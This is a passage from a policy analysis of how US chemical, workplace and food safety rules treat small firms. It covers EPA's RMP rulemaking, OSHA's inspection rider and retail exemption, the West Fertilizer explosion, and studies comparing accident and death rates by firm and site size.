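EPA chose several options that it expected to spare small firms without exempting them. For instance, it proposed outside audits only for sites that had had a reportable accident. This would cost $5.0 million a year, compared with $96.2 million for the most expensive option. EPA expected large firms to pay most of it because small firms' sites had a minority of the accidents from 2004 to 2013:

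342/1,517 = 23 percent

The pattern doesn't hold in every industry. Among distributors of farm chemicals, 91 of the 156 accidents happened at small firms' sites, so a test based on accidents would give them less relief.

EPA also argued that the requirement to study safer technology would fall mainly on large firms. It said small businesses made up about 10 percent of the refineries and chemical manufacturers in the program and 20 percent of the paper mills, well below their 39 percent share of all sites. But the numbers behind these percentages, such as 54 of 530 for chemical manufacturing, match the accident counts in another table in the same notice. EPA seems to have compared small firms' share of accidents in those industries with their share of sites overall. Its conclusion may still be right, since many refineries belong to large companies, but these figures don't show it.

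### What EPA changed in 2017

The final rule adopted some of the panel's suggestions, according to EPA (2017), but gave the relief to firms of every size.

| Suggestion from the panel or Advocacy | EPA's decision in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Simplify the independence rules for auditors of small businesses | Only the leader of the audit team had to meet the independence and competence tests, whatever the firm's size |
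| Investigate the root causes of reportable releases only | Near misses stayed in, but EPA clarified that minor ones did not count |
| Study safer technology only when designing a new process | Not adopted |
| Hold fewer emergency exercises | EPA reduced the required frequency |
| Let small businesses post information instead of holding a public meeting after an accident | Every site had to hold a meeting, but within 90 days instead of 30 |

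Advocacy's request on public meetings was similar to the option Congress had given small businesses in 1999. EPA replied that neighbors should have a chance to talk with the plant's staff, and suggested cheap venues such as schools and churches.

EPA also opposed exempting small firms from emergency planning, partly because of the accident that led to the revision. In the proposal, it noted that the depot in West, Texas, where the accident happened, would probably have counted as a small entity. It concluded that such sites must prepare with local responders "even if they are small".

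EPA limited the new duties according to a site's accident record, industry and program level, and whether it ran its own emergency response. These criteria correlate somewhat with size, but a small company that had had an accident would need an outside audit, while a large company with no accidents would not.

### From the 2017 rule to the 2026 proposal

The largest relief came from later reversals that applied to all regulated companies. By March 2017 EPA had agreed to reconsider the rule after a coalition whose members included refining, oil and gas, chemical and manufacturing companies petitioned it to do so (EPA). In 2019 it removed most of the new prevention duties because it had concluded that enforcing the existing rules at a subset of sites would work better (EPA). It restored many of the duties in 2024.

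EPA's 2026 proposal to limit the study of safer technology to new processes resembles the idea the panel raised ten years earlier, and it too would apply to firms of every size.

EPA certified that the 2026 proposal would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, so it didn't need to do an initial analysis or convene a panel. It counted 2,257 small private entities and 590 small governments. All but four of the private entities would get some relief, and those four might have costs of 1 to 3 percent of revenue. The 2016 count was of sites, and one firm can own several, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show that small firms have left the program.

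PolicyRisk's *EPA Pushes Common Sense for Chemical Risk Prevention* puts the average saving for a small private entity at $87,400 over ten years. If that is right, then

2,257 × $8,740 = $19.7 million a year

which is only about 8 percent of the total annual savings that EPA expects. Small governments would save an average of $215 a year. Most of the money would therefore go to larger companies.

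### Who speaks for small firms?

Critics argue that large companies use the panels to weaken rules. The Center for Effective Government's *Gaming the Rules* found that trade associations advised panels, and that Advocacy met with the associations and the small entity representatives beforehand and helped develop comments. It also criticized the public's limited access to the panels' documents. Its recommendations included written criteria for who could serve as a representative, according to Safety+Health's *Small businesses underrepresented in rulemaking process, report says*.

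Trade groups were active around the OSHA panel. At a 2015 roundtable described by SGIA (2015), a printing trade association, a lawyer from Arent Fox explained PSM and RMP from a small-business perspective, and an Advocacy official said that OSHA and EPA were planning panels on them. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, which represents some of the world's largest companies, also submitted comments (*API Comments on OSHA PSM SBREFA Background Document*, 2016).

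This doesn't show that the large companies got their way. OSHA said it had no legal duty to consider comments from anyone except the small entity representatives. It also opened its calls to the public and put the documents in the public docket, so the complaint about secrecy applies less to this panel.

Some trade groups also have a good claim to speak for small firms. ARA (2016), the association of farm suppliers, commented on how OSHA treats retailers that sell ammonia, an issue many small businesses face. A farm store owner may not have time to read a long technical document, but an association can read it for hundreds of owners. However, an association with both large and small members has little reason to ask for relief that only the small ones can use.

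Defenders say panels give agencies practical knowledge. The main example in American Action Forum's *Estimating the Effect of Small Business Panel Reform* is an EPA rule on pollution from small gasoline engines. The panel recommended later deadlines and simpler certification, which EPA adopted. The think tank says this saved small businesses $36.4 million in the first year and $5.6 million a year after that. These figures don't account for any extra pollution the later deadlines may have allowed.

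### Do panels delay safety rules?

OSHA's revision of its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard is the obvious example for critics of small-business review. SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard* reproduces a timetable in which OSHA asked for information in December 2013, began preparing for the small-business panel in June 2015 and received the panel's report in August 2016. OSHA held its next public meeting in October 2022 and was still analyzing comments in 2024.

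The Chemical Safety Board had been asking OSHA to extend its process safety management (PSM) standard to atmospheric tanks since investigating a fatal 2001 explosion at the Motiva refinery in Delaware. It repeated the request in 2018 after an explosion at a Packaging Corporation of America mill. OSHA replied by describing the information it had requested and the small-business review panel it had completed two years earlier (CSB).

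Preparing and running the panel took about 14 months, but more than six years passed between its report and the next public meeting. The Act doesn't require such a gap, and changes of administration and OSHA's other priorities probably explain more of the delay than the panel does. EPA, which had to follow the same procedure, went from convening its panel to a final rule in just over 14 months.

### The cost per employee and Advocacy's disputed estimate

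Defenders also argue that the same duty costs a small firm more per worker. EPA's 2016 estimates support them. For a simple site that handled its own emergencies, the lowest estimate was $6,743 with fewer than 20 workers and $7,870 with 20 or more. If the smaller site has 10 workers and the larger one has 200, then

smaller site: $6,743/10 = $674 per worker

larger site: $7,870/200 = $39 per worker

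The best-known general estimate is much more controversial. *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010), which Advocacy commissioned from the economists Nicole Crain and Mark Crain, put the cost of federal regulation at $1.75 trillion a year. It estimated the cost per employee at $10,585 for firms with fewer than 20 workers and $7,755 for firms with 500 or more.

About 70 percent of the total was for what they called economic regulation. They estimated this part by comparing countries' incomes with World Bank ratings of their regulatory quality. The Congressional Research Service and other critics questioned whether such ratings, based heavily on surveys and opinions, could support a dollar figure for the United States. Advocacy itself later warned that people had presented theoretical estimates from the study as verifiable facts.

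The criticism badly weakens the $1.75 trillion total, but the gap between small and large firms doesn't depend on the disputed part. The study assigned $4,120 per employee of economic regulation to the smallest firms and $5,835 to the largest. Without it, the gap would be wider:

fewer than 20 workers: $10,585 − $4,120 = $6,465

500 or more workers: $7,755 − $5,835 = $1,920

Most of the remaining gap comes from environmental rules, and its size depends on how the economists divided those costs among firms. EPA's estimates are better evidence on chemical safety because they cover specific duties at the sites that would have to carry them out. Neither set of numbers shows that a small site needs fewer precautions.

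### How agencies used the Act in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 told agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. An agency that is removing duties can often avoid the Act's more demanding steps. EPA certified its 2026 RMP proposal, for example, on the grounds that only adverse effects on small entities matter and that the rule would relieve their burden. EPA has long read the Act this way, but the reading has more effect when so many of its proposals remove duties.

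The Act therefore slows the addition of safety duties more than their removal. A proposal to add outside audits may need a panel and two analyses, while one to drop them may need only a certification. This makes sense if the Act is meant only to protect small firms from costs. But weaker rules can hurt small businesses near a plant, and agencies don't count them when certifying a rule unless it regulates them too.

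The Prove It Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would let small entities ask the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy to review an agency's certification that a rule won't significantly affect them. A small firm could use this review to challenge the cost estimates for a new chemical rule, but people living next to a chemical plant could not use it to challenge a repeal.

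## Where the law does exempt or spare small firms

Reviewing a rule's effects on small businesses rarely leads an agency to exempt them from a safety duty. But Congress has exempted some small food producers, and it has restricted OSHA inspections of many small employers without changing those employers' safety duties. These cases limit the claim that small firms get lower fees but not lighter safety regulation.

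### The budget rider on OSHA inspections

Every year Congress attaches a condition, called a rider, to OSHA's budget that bars the agency from spending money on routine safety inspections of certain small employers. An employer is exempt from these inspections if it has had no more than ten employees at any time in the past 12 months and its industry's injury rate is below the national average. The rate counts injuries and illnesses that keep someone off work or force a change of duties. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations Under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2026) describes both tests and lists the current cut-off as 1.4 cases per 100 full-time workers a year.

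The headcount covers the whole employer, so an eight-person depot that belongs to a multinational doesn't qualify.

The rider has exceptions, which the agency sets out for its inspectors in OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024). OSHA can still act on:

- a complaint from a current employee
- an imminent danger
- a health hazard
- an accident that kills an employee or puts at least two in the hospital
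- a claim that the employer punished someone for using their rights under the Act

Some of these powers are narrower than usual. When an employee complains about a safety hazard, OSHA can cite the employer but can fine it only for a willful violation or for failing to fix the problem in time. If a machine cuts off one worker's hand, the employer must report it, but OSHA can't inspect based on that report alone. If a neighbor reports an unsafe ladder, OSHA generally can't phone the employer about it.

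The rider limits OSHA's enforcement but doesn't change the standard. A nine-person firm with 3,000 pounds of chlorine in one process must still meet every PSM requirement, and OSHA can cite it if a leak kills someone. EPA can inspect the same site under RMP, because the rider restricts only OSHA's funding. A state with its own workplace safety program can also inspect small employers if it pays for the inspections itself.

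An industry's injury rate is a poor guide to the danger of a chemical plant because it mostly reflects common accidents such as falls and strained backs. A plant can run for decades without a serious leak and then have a disaster. In its budget request for fiscal 2017, the U.S. Department of Labor asked Congress to let OSHA inspect small non-farm sites with processes covered by PSM or RMP. The rider still has no exception for these sites.

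It may matter less than it seems, because OSHA rarely makes routine visits to anyone. According to 2025 testimony posted by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, the agency has $632 million for 11.8 million workplaces:

$632 million / 11.8 million = about $54 per workplace

Still, a large firm has to allow for the chance of a surprise visit, while a small one in a low-injury industry mostly doesn't.

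OSHA also cuts fines for small employers. In 2025, according to the law firm Ogletree, OSHA raised the size limit for its largest reduction for most violations, 70 percent, from 10 employees to 25. A $10,000 fine could fall to $3,000, though the firm would still have to correct the violation.

### Injury records and small farms

An employer that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous calendar year doesn't have to keep OSHA's routine records of injuries and illnesses, unless the government asks it to in writing. Unlike the rider, this exemption removes a duty. Workforce Bulletin calls it partial because small employers must still report the most serious accidents, which now include any death, in-patient hospital stay, amputation or loss of an eye. The exemption saves paperwork but leaves OSHA with less information about which small firms are dangerous.

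The rider spares small farms much more than other small employers. A farm qualifies if it has ten or fewer employees, not counting the farmer's immediate family, and has had no temporary labor camp in the past 12 months. OSHA can't spend money to enforce any of its rules at these farms, even after a death.

| Can OSHA do this? | Small employer in a low-injury industry | Small farm |
|---|---|---|
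| Routine safety inspection | No | No |
| Routine health inspection | Yes | No |
| Inspection after an employee's complaint | Yes, with limits on fines | No |
| Inspection after a death | Yes | No |
| Advice and training | Yes | No |

Suppose a worker suffocates in a grain bin on a farm with nine employees. OSHA can't investigate if the farm grew the grain, but it can if the farm was running a business that stored other farmers' grain.

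This is formally a limit on spending, but in practice it is close to an exemption, and an older OSHA directive describes these farms as exempt from all of OSHA's rules. Low risk can't be the reason, because farming, forestry and fishing had about 20 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 3.5 across all industries.

### The retail exemption from PSM

PSM doesn't apply to retail facilities. When OSHA issued the standard in 1992, it explained that these businesses generally sell chemicals in small packages, and gave gas stations as an example. In later letters, it used a much broader test that counted a site as retail if more than half its income came from selling hazardous chemicals directly to end users. A dealer with 34,000 pounds of ammonia could be exempt because its customers were farmers, even though PSM covered the family cold store with 11,000 pounds.

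The exemption depends on the site's business, so a national chain of farm stores can use it too, though many of the exempt dealers are small.

In July 2015 OSHA withdrew the 50 percent test and limited the exemption to businesses that federal industry codes class as retail trade, which generally excluded bulk fertilizer dealers. The fertilizer industry said this would bring more than 3,800 sites under PSM, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

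OSHA made the change in a memorandum, without seeking public comment. That December it agreed not to cite the newly covered sites before October 2016. Safety News Alert reported that language in the 2016 federal budget had stopped OSHA from inspecting the smaller of those sites.

In September 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the memorandum after farm suppliers sued. It held that OSHA had in effect issued a new safety standard and should have asked for comments first. OSHA could still narrow the exemption through a proper rulemaking, but it does not seem to have done so, and the 50 percent test applies again.

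### The West Fertilizer explosion

The West Fertilizer Company was one of these dealers. It was a family-owned business in West, Texas, a city of about 2,800 people, and it blended fertilizer and sold it to farmers. It kept 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins inside a wooden building. Fire and contamination can make this fertilizer explode.

At about 7:29 p.m. on April 17, 2013, people reported smoke coming from the building. The volunteer firefighters who responded had no training for this kind of fire and probably didn't know that the fertilizer could detonate. Roughly 30 tons of it detonated about 20 minutes after the first reports.

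The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. It damaged over 150 buildings off site, including three schools, an apartment complex and a 145-bed nursing home. The nearest school, 552 feet away, was wrecked, but classes had ended for the day.

Investigators had not settled the cause of the fire when the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported in January 2016. That May the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives said someone had set it deliberately, though no one seems to have been convicted. The Board thought the wooden bins, other building materials and lack of sprinklers had plausibly helped turn the fire into an explosion.

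The company had two dangerous chemicals, and the law treated them differently:

| | Ammonium nitrate | Anhydrous ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on site | 80,000 to 120,000 pounds in the building, plus 100 tons in a railcar | 34,000 pounds |
| PSM | Not on the list | On the list, but the retail exemption applied |
| RMP | Not on the list | Applied |

OSHA left ammonium nitrate off the PSM list even though it was rated as reactive as some listed chemicals. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up, citing limited resources and other priorities. The Synergist's *CSB* (2016) reports that the Chemical Safety Board concluded neither OSHA's rules nor EPA's dealt with ammonium nitrate adequately.

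OSHA's separate explosives standard did apply to ammonium nitrate stocks above 1,000 pounds. But it allowed wooden bins if the owner protected the wood from soaking up the chemical, and it required sprinklers only for bagged stocks above 2,500 tons. The company's staff knew little about this standard. In 1997 a major fertilizer trade association had told EPA that the standard didn't apply to sites without explosives. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says the association was wrong.

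OSHA had last inspected the company in 1985, when it cited violations involving ammonia, respiratory protection and recordkeeping. After the explosion it issued 24 citations, including nine for serious violations of the explosives standard.

The Department of Homeland Security's security rules also required the company to report ammonium nitrate stocks of 2,000 pounds or more. The company had up to 60 times that amount but never reported it, so the department didn't know about the stock until it exploded.

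The company's liability insurance was tiny compared with the damage, and it filed for bankruptcy:

$1 million of cover / $230 million of insurance-related losses = 0.4 percent

Texas did not require a fertilizer store beside a school to carry liability insurance, though it required $1.5 million of coverage for amusement rides. An earlier insurer inspected the site every year and complained about exposed wiring and the lack of a safety program, but its surveys never looked at the danger of an ammonium nitrate fire. It decided in 2009 not to renew the policy. The next insurer does not appear to have inspected the site at all, and its lawyer told the Board that a $1 million policy didn't call for much activity on site.

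### How much did the company's size matter?

The company's small size probably explains some of its failings. It had no structured safety program, and in 2009 its insurer knew of no safety meeting there in the previous three years. A larger firm would probably have had someone whose job was to know the explosives standard. The owners corrected several violations after state and federal regulators pointed them out, so an inspection might have helped.

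The rider could have prevented a routine inspection in some years, if the company had ten or fewer employees and its industry had a below-average injury rate. But OSHA rarely enforced these storage rules against anyone. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found 19 sites that OSHA had cited for violating them from 1974 to 1999, about half of them explosives businesses. It found no citations between 1999 and the explosion.

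Firm size doesn't explain the wooden bins, since El Dorado Chemical, one of only two American manufacturers of this fertilizer, stored it in a wooden warehouse in Bryan, Texas. A fire destroyed the warehouse in 2009 and forced more than 80,000 people to evacuate, but the fertilizer didn't explode. The company rebuilt in concrete because its insurer insisted. Four years later, the Board's investigators found that the building and bins at another El Dorado site could also burn.

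Firm size doesn't explain the gap in the lists either, since a multinational with the same amount of ammonium nitrate would also have been outside PSM and RMP. The retail exemption did excuse West Fertilizer from PSM for its ammonia, but the ammonia didn't explode. The Board argues that PSM might still have helped, because the company would have had to study where its ammonia tanks stood and might have noticed the danger from the building next to them.

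Adding ammonium nitrate to OSHA's PSM list would have been more direct but not enough, because the retail exemption, under the 50 percent test, would have excused the company from those duties as well. Adding it to EPA's RMP list would probably have worked better, because RMP already applied to the company's ammonia. Neither OSHA nor EPA seems to have listed it since.

### Small food producers who sell locally

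The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 goes further than the OSHA rider, because it changes the standard itself for some small producers. Under the Act, FDA sets rules for growing fruit and vegetables that people often eat raw, including rules on water, manure and workers' hygiene. A farm is exempt from most of them if it meets two tests:

- Its food sales averaged less than $500,000 a year over the past three years. The limit rises with inflation.
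- It made more than half of those sales to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles.

The exemption depends on both the farm's size and who buys its food. A farm with $400,000 in sales qualifies if it sells $220,000 worth to local restaurants and shoppers, but not if it sells everything to a distributor. A farm with $5 million in sales doesn't qualify even if it sells only at its own stand. Small food processors can also get lighter duties under related rules.

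An exempt farm must still give its name and address to buyers, and it can't lawfully sell contaminated food. FDA can withdraw the exemption if it links an outbreak to the farm or finds conditions there that threaten public health.

Jon Tester, a Montana senator and farmer, led the campaign for the exemption. Supporters argued that testing and paperwork would cost small farms too large a share of their sales, and that a local farm's mistakes reach few people and its customers know where to complain. By contrast, a Colorado farm shipped contaminated cantaloupes through the national food system in 2011, causing an outbreak that sickened 147 people in 28 states and killed 33. That farm was also a family business, but its wide distribution would have disqualified it from the exemption.

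Consumer groups and large produce companies replied that bacteria are just as dangerous on a small farm. The large companies had a commercial interest in making their competitors follow the same rules, but the objection is a good one. In 2011, *E. coli* in strawberries from an Oregon farm sickened more than a dozen people and killed at least one, and much of the fruit had gone to roadside stands and farmers' markets. Small outbreaks are harder to detect because a few cases in one county may look unrelated, so a lack of known outbreaks from exempt farms is weak evidence that they are safe.

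Both sides can be right, because a serving of lettuce from an exempt farm could be as risky as any other, or riskier, while the worst outbreak the farm could cause is much smaller than one from a large farm. The exemption makes sense if the main aim is to prevent large outbreaks, but it does little to protect individual people who eat the farm's lettuce.

### Why some exemptions survive

The law seems to spare some small firms partly because any one site can do only limited harm. A vegetable stall can't sicken people in 28 states, and an accident on a small farm usually kills one or two workers. Congress hasn't given small firms a similar exemption for reactors or anthrax, where a single failure could hurt many people. But small accidents add up, so this reasoning can leave many deaths unaddressed.

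It may also matter whether the people at risk chose to deal with the firm. Someone who buys lettuce at a farm stand has chosen the seller, whereas people in the nursing home in West, Texas, had no say in how the company stored its fertilizer. But the shopper can't see *E. coli*, and a farm worker may have few other jobs to choose from, which weakens the argument.

The retail exemption fits neither explanation. A dealer's ammonia tank can endanger a neighborhood, and the exemption survived because OSHA tried to narrow it without following the required procedure.

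Politics probably explains a good deal about these exemptions. The small-farm clause, the retail exemption and the food exemption all help farmers or their suppliers, and farmers have influential allies in Congress. But farms are also numerous, scattered and expensive to inspect, so it is hard to say how much of their special treatment comes from lobbying and how much from the difficulty of inspecting them.

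The food exemption is the best justified of the three, because its sales limit is some guide to the possible harm. A farm with $400,000 in sales can grow only a limited amount of lettuce. Revenue is a much worse guide when copies of a product cost almost nothing, since a company that gives away an AI model could have no revenue and millions of users.

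## Do smaller facilities and firms have worse safety records?

Congress exempted small farms for reasons other than safety, and EPA did not prove that small chemical plants are dangerous when it refused to exempt them. There is more evidence about small sites than about small companies, and some small sites belong to multinationals.

### Accidents per site, per worker and per pound

A ranking of large and small sites can reverse depending on what one divides the accidents by. Suppose that 100 farm depots and 100 food factories all use ammonia. The figures are invented:

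| | Farm depots | Food factories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at each site | 10 | 200 |
| Ammonia at each site | 60,000 pounds | 100,000 pounds |
| Accidents at all 100 sites in ten years | 5 | 20 |
| Accidents per 100 sites | 5 | 20 |
| Accidents per 1,000 workers | 5 | 1 |
| Accidents per million pounds | 0.8 | 2 |

The factories have four times as many accidents per site as the depots, and also more per pound of ammonia. But the depots have five times as many accidents per worker.

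Someone choosing a job should care most about the accident rate per worker, while someone buying a house near a site should care about the accident rate per site and how far the worst leak would reach. A regulator deciding whether the same tank should carry the same legal duties regardless of who owns it would want to compare depots and factories that hold similar amounts of hazardous material.

### Accident histories at chemical plants

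Sites covered by the RMP rule must give EPA a five-year accident history. *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release of Chemicals* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe, 2003) analyzed the first set of filings, and *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis to a second set.

In the first set, 15,145 sites reported 1,896 accidents. Most sites had none, 1,173 had at least one, and 338 had more than one. The sites with repeated accidents therefore had

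1,896 − (1,173 − 338) = 1,061 accidents

which is 56 percent of the total at about 2 percent of the sites. Most sites of any size had a clean record.

A site with fewer than 10 employees had less than a 3 percent chance of an accident in the five years, while one with 1,000 employees had a chance of nearly 30 percent. Dividing by headcount reverses the order, as in the invented example:

small site: 3 percent / 10 workers = 0.3 percent per worker

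large site: 30 percent / 1,000 workers = 0.03 percent per worker

These figures are rough, partly because a large site is more likely to have several accidents, but the gap is tenfold, so they could be quite inaccurate and still show a difference.

Larger sites also tend to hold more chemicals. The researchers measured this with

total hazard = Σ log₂(qᵢ/Qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the most that the site holds of chemical i and Qᵢ is EPA's threshold for it. A site with one chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, and so does a site with five chemicals at twice their thresholds. The chance of an accident was below 4 percent for sites that scored under 5 and about 40 percent for those that scored between 50 and 150.

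Headcount and hazard score explained only about half of the extra risk at sites covered by the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard (Kleindorfer and colleagues). The hazard score is based on pounds of chemicals and leaves out temperature, pressure and process complexity. It therefore probably understates the danger at many of those sites, so the unexplained risk doesn't mean that PSM causes accidents.

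EPA's 2016 figures, described earlier, sort sites by the size of the owner. Dividing the accidents from 2004 to 2013 by the number of sites gives:

small entities' sites: 342/4,910 = 7.0 accidents per 100 sites

all other sites: 1,175/7,632 = 15.4 accidents per 100 sites

Small entities' sites averaged fewer than half as many accidents as other sites. But this comparison doesn't adjust for the quantity or kind of chemical, so it doesn't establish whether a small firm would run the same tank more safely than a larger one.

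Kleindorfer and colleagues came closer to answering that with a study of 306 parent companies that owned 2,023 sites. They compared each company's accidents with its finances in the previous year, adjusting for the average headcount and hazard score of its sites. Each additional $1 billion in sales went with a 1.9 percent lower risk of an accident and a 2.6 percent lower risk of an injury. If the first relationship held over a wider range, a company with $10 billion more in sales would have

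1 − 0.981¹⁰ = 17 percent less risk of an accident at a similar site.

This is fairly good evidence that the largest chemical companies run safer plants than somewhat smaller ones. It is weak evidence about a 12-person firm, because the study included only companies with public accounts, which owned about 13 percent of the registered sites. The data are also from the 1990s, and the relationship between size and safety may have changed since.

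### Workplace deaths at small sites and in small companies

In a 2006 study, John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, separated site size from company size. They started with 17,481 deaths that OSHA and state agencies had investigated from 1992 to 2001, and divided the deaths in each size group by its number of workers. The data leave out most highway crashes and assaults. The main comparison also excludes construction, where it is hard to define a single workplace.

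Manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers had 8.1 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, compared with 1.1 at sites with 1,000 or more. This might suggest that small companies are dangerous employers, but the rates look different once the company's size is taken into account:

| Workers at the site | Company in the same size group as the site | Company with 100 to 249 workers | Company with 1,000 or more workers |
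|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 6.9 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| 20 to 49 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 50 to 99 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

At the smallest sites, workers employed by the smallest companies died at a third of the rate of those employed by companies with 100 to 249 employees. Their death rate was also slightly lower than at the largest companies' small sites. The researchers suggested that an on-site owner might feel more responsible for workers than a hired manager would, but they had no direct evidence for this.

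Recording errors may explain part of the gap. OSHA's inspectors generally wrote down whatever headcounts the company gave them (RAND). Companies with 20 to 49 workers had 80 deaths at sites with fewer than 20, a rate of 33.1. Suppose that half of those deaths actually happened at one-site companies whose managers had counted only one department. Moving those 40 deaths to the right group would have very different effects on the two rates:

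small sites of these companies: 33.1 × 40/80 = 16.6

one-site companies: 2.3 × 354/314 = 2.6

The first rate is very sensitive to errors because few people work at such sites. But even after this correction, it would be more than twice the rate at the smallest companies.

A second analysis used OSHA's headcounts for both the sites with deaths and the comparison sites, which should reduce this problem. Among sites of a given size, the risk again rose with company size, then fell at companies with 1,000 or more workers, though it was still higher there than at the smallest companies. However, the comparison sites came from routine inspections, which exclude employers with ten or fewer workers, so this analysis is weakest for the smallest firms.

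The mix of industries also matters. *Small Businesses with High Fatality Rates* reports that death rates are often higher in industries where small workplaces dominate. Logging is an extreme example, and excluding it lowers the rate at the smallest manufacturing sites from 8.1 to 4.9. But within narrower industries, the smallest sites still had the highest death rate in eight of nine manufacturing industries and 13 of 20 others.

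RAND researchers concluded that the record of small, single-site companies might justify regulating them more lightly, and that OSHA might do better to focus on mid-sized companies with small sites. That may be reasonable for ordinary workplace dangers, but the conclusion doesn't extend to hazards such as an ammonia tank. About 84 percent of the deaths in OSHA's file came from accidents that killed one person, such as a fall or an electrocution, and a firm that is good at preventing those may still have no plan for a toxic gas release.

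A high rate per worker also doesn't tell OSHA where inspections would save the most lives. If the risk per worker at an 8-person site is five times the risk at a larger one, the two sites have the same expected number of deaths when the larger site has

5 × 8 = 40 workers.

If an inspection reduces risk by the same percentage at either site, it would do more good at any site with more than 40 workers. But some research found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by a larger percentage at smaller sites, which would be a reason to inspect more of them (RAND).

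### Mines, reactors and drug factories

The evidence points fairly clearly to more deaths per worker at small mines. A National Research Council committee reported in 1982 that underground coal mines with 50 or fewer workers had roughly three times the death rate of mines with more than 250. In RAND's data, oil and gas service sites with fewer than 20 workers had 73.4 deaths per 100,000 workers, compared with 5.7 at sites with 1,000 or more. Small mines often work thinner seams with older equipment, so part of the difference may come from the job itself. The figures also don't separate independent mines from those that work under contract for a large coal company.

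For reactors, the best-known study compares types of owner, not sizes. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the sold reactors with how it changed at the others over the same years, which removes industry-wide trends.

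Hausman found that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare. She thinks the new owners were more careful because they lost a lot of money whenever a reactor shut down, while regulated utilities could pass more of their costs on to customers. She adds that this depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it may not hold for a plant that is about to close anyway.

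The finding has not held up very well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with its methods and data and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The evidence still gives little reason to think the sales made reactors less safe. But many of the buyers were large companies, so the evidence doesn't show how safely a 30-person start-up would run a reactor.

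Both small and large drug manufacturers have had safety scandals. The New England Compounding Center was a fairly small company. But Ranbaxy was one of the world's larger makers of generic drugs when its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 over adulterated drugs and agreed to pay $500 million. Two cases are too few to show whether smaller or larger companies have worse records.

Recalls would also be difficult to compare, because a large company has more products to recall and a company that tests its drugs carefully may find more defects. A fair comparison would count defects per dose and separate tablets from sterile injections, which are harder to make. The approval rates of small sponsors wouldn't help much, because an application can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the factory.

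### How missing reports and closed firms distort the comparison

Small workplaces often look safe when researchers count minor injuries and dangerous when they count deaths. The government's injury survey has regularly found low rates of lost workdays at the smallest sites. Even in mining, the smallest sites had the second-lowest rate (RAND). Similarly, small sites in British manufacturing had more major injuries but fewer of the less serious ones.

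The most likely reason for small employers' low injury rates is that they report fewer of their minor injuries. *Establishment Size and Risk of Occupational Injury* (Oleinick, Gluck and Guire, 1995) considered other explanations, including differences in the workforce, the types of injury and staff turnover, but none accounted for the low rates. The RAND researchers used deaths because they are harder to hide.

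Under-reporting may also affect who gets inspected. The budget rider on OSHA inspections exempts small employers from routine inspections if their industry has a low injury rate. If small employers leave many injuries unrecorded, an industry with many such employers could fall below the cut-off, and they would escape routine inspections because their records are incomplete.

Counts of violations have a different problem, since an agency mostly finds violations where it inspects. Investigations of deaths partly avoid this, because OSHA investigates fatal accidents at most small firms too. Federal OSHA cited serious violations in 72 percent of the deaths it investigated at manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers and 54 percent at sites with 1,000 or more. In states that run their own programs, the figures were 60 and 67 percent. So it isn't clear that a death at a small site is more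 likely to involve a violation. But the death rate is so much higher at small sites that deaths involving violations are still more common per worker there.

EPA's records also have gaps. The headcount on the form excludes contractors, so a plant that relies on them may look smaller than it is. Some sites may not have filed when they should have, which seems more likely for small firms that have never heard of the rule. About 23 percent of the accidents in each set of filings had no reported injuries, damage or evacuations, which suggests companies disagreed about what to report.

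The companies that still file also differ from those that stopped. The number of sites that filed fell from 15,145 to 12,065 in five years, in large part because owners cut their stocks below the thresholds or diluted their chemicals (Kleindorfer and colleagues). Other firms may have gone bankrupt after an accident and never filed another history. If small firms are more likely to close after an accident, the remaining filings will make small firms look safer than they were.

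Accident counts are also weak evidence about disasters. In the second set of filings, 15 of the 44 worker deaths came from one explosion, at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. BP was one of the largest companies in the world. With so few disasters, one more or one fewer at a small firm could change the ranking.

### Why size might affect how careful a company is

Larger workplaces are much more likely to have someone whose job is safety. In a survey from the early 1980s, 59 percent of sites with 500 or more workers employed safety or industrial hygiene staff, compared with 2 percent of sites with 8 to 99. Safety training was also more common at large sites (81 percent compared with 28 percent) (RAND).

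A company with many sites can learn from an accident at one and change its practice at the others. A small firm may go decades without a serious leak and so have little experience to learn from. But a company with many sites also has to coordinate them, and its head office may not know what happens at a remote depot. This could be one reason mid-sized companies had such high death rates at small sites.

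Insurers can make accidents more expensive for a company by raising its premium afterward. They do this much less for small firms, whose few claims are a poor guide to future losses. In an older example from North Carolina, an insurer gave a firm's own record no weight if the firm's expected losses were $15,000, 39 percent weight if they were $250,000, and full weight if they were $1 million. A firm with $15,000 in expected losses would pay the average premium for its industry whether or not it was careful.

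The outside pressure on a small firm to operate safely also depends a good deal on its customers. A multinational that buys from a small chemical maker can audit the plant and threaten to switch suppliers, whereas a farmer who buys a few bags of fertilizer probably can't.

### The judgment-proof problem

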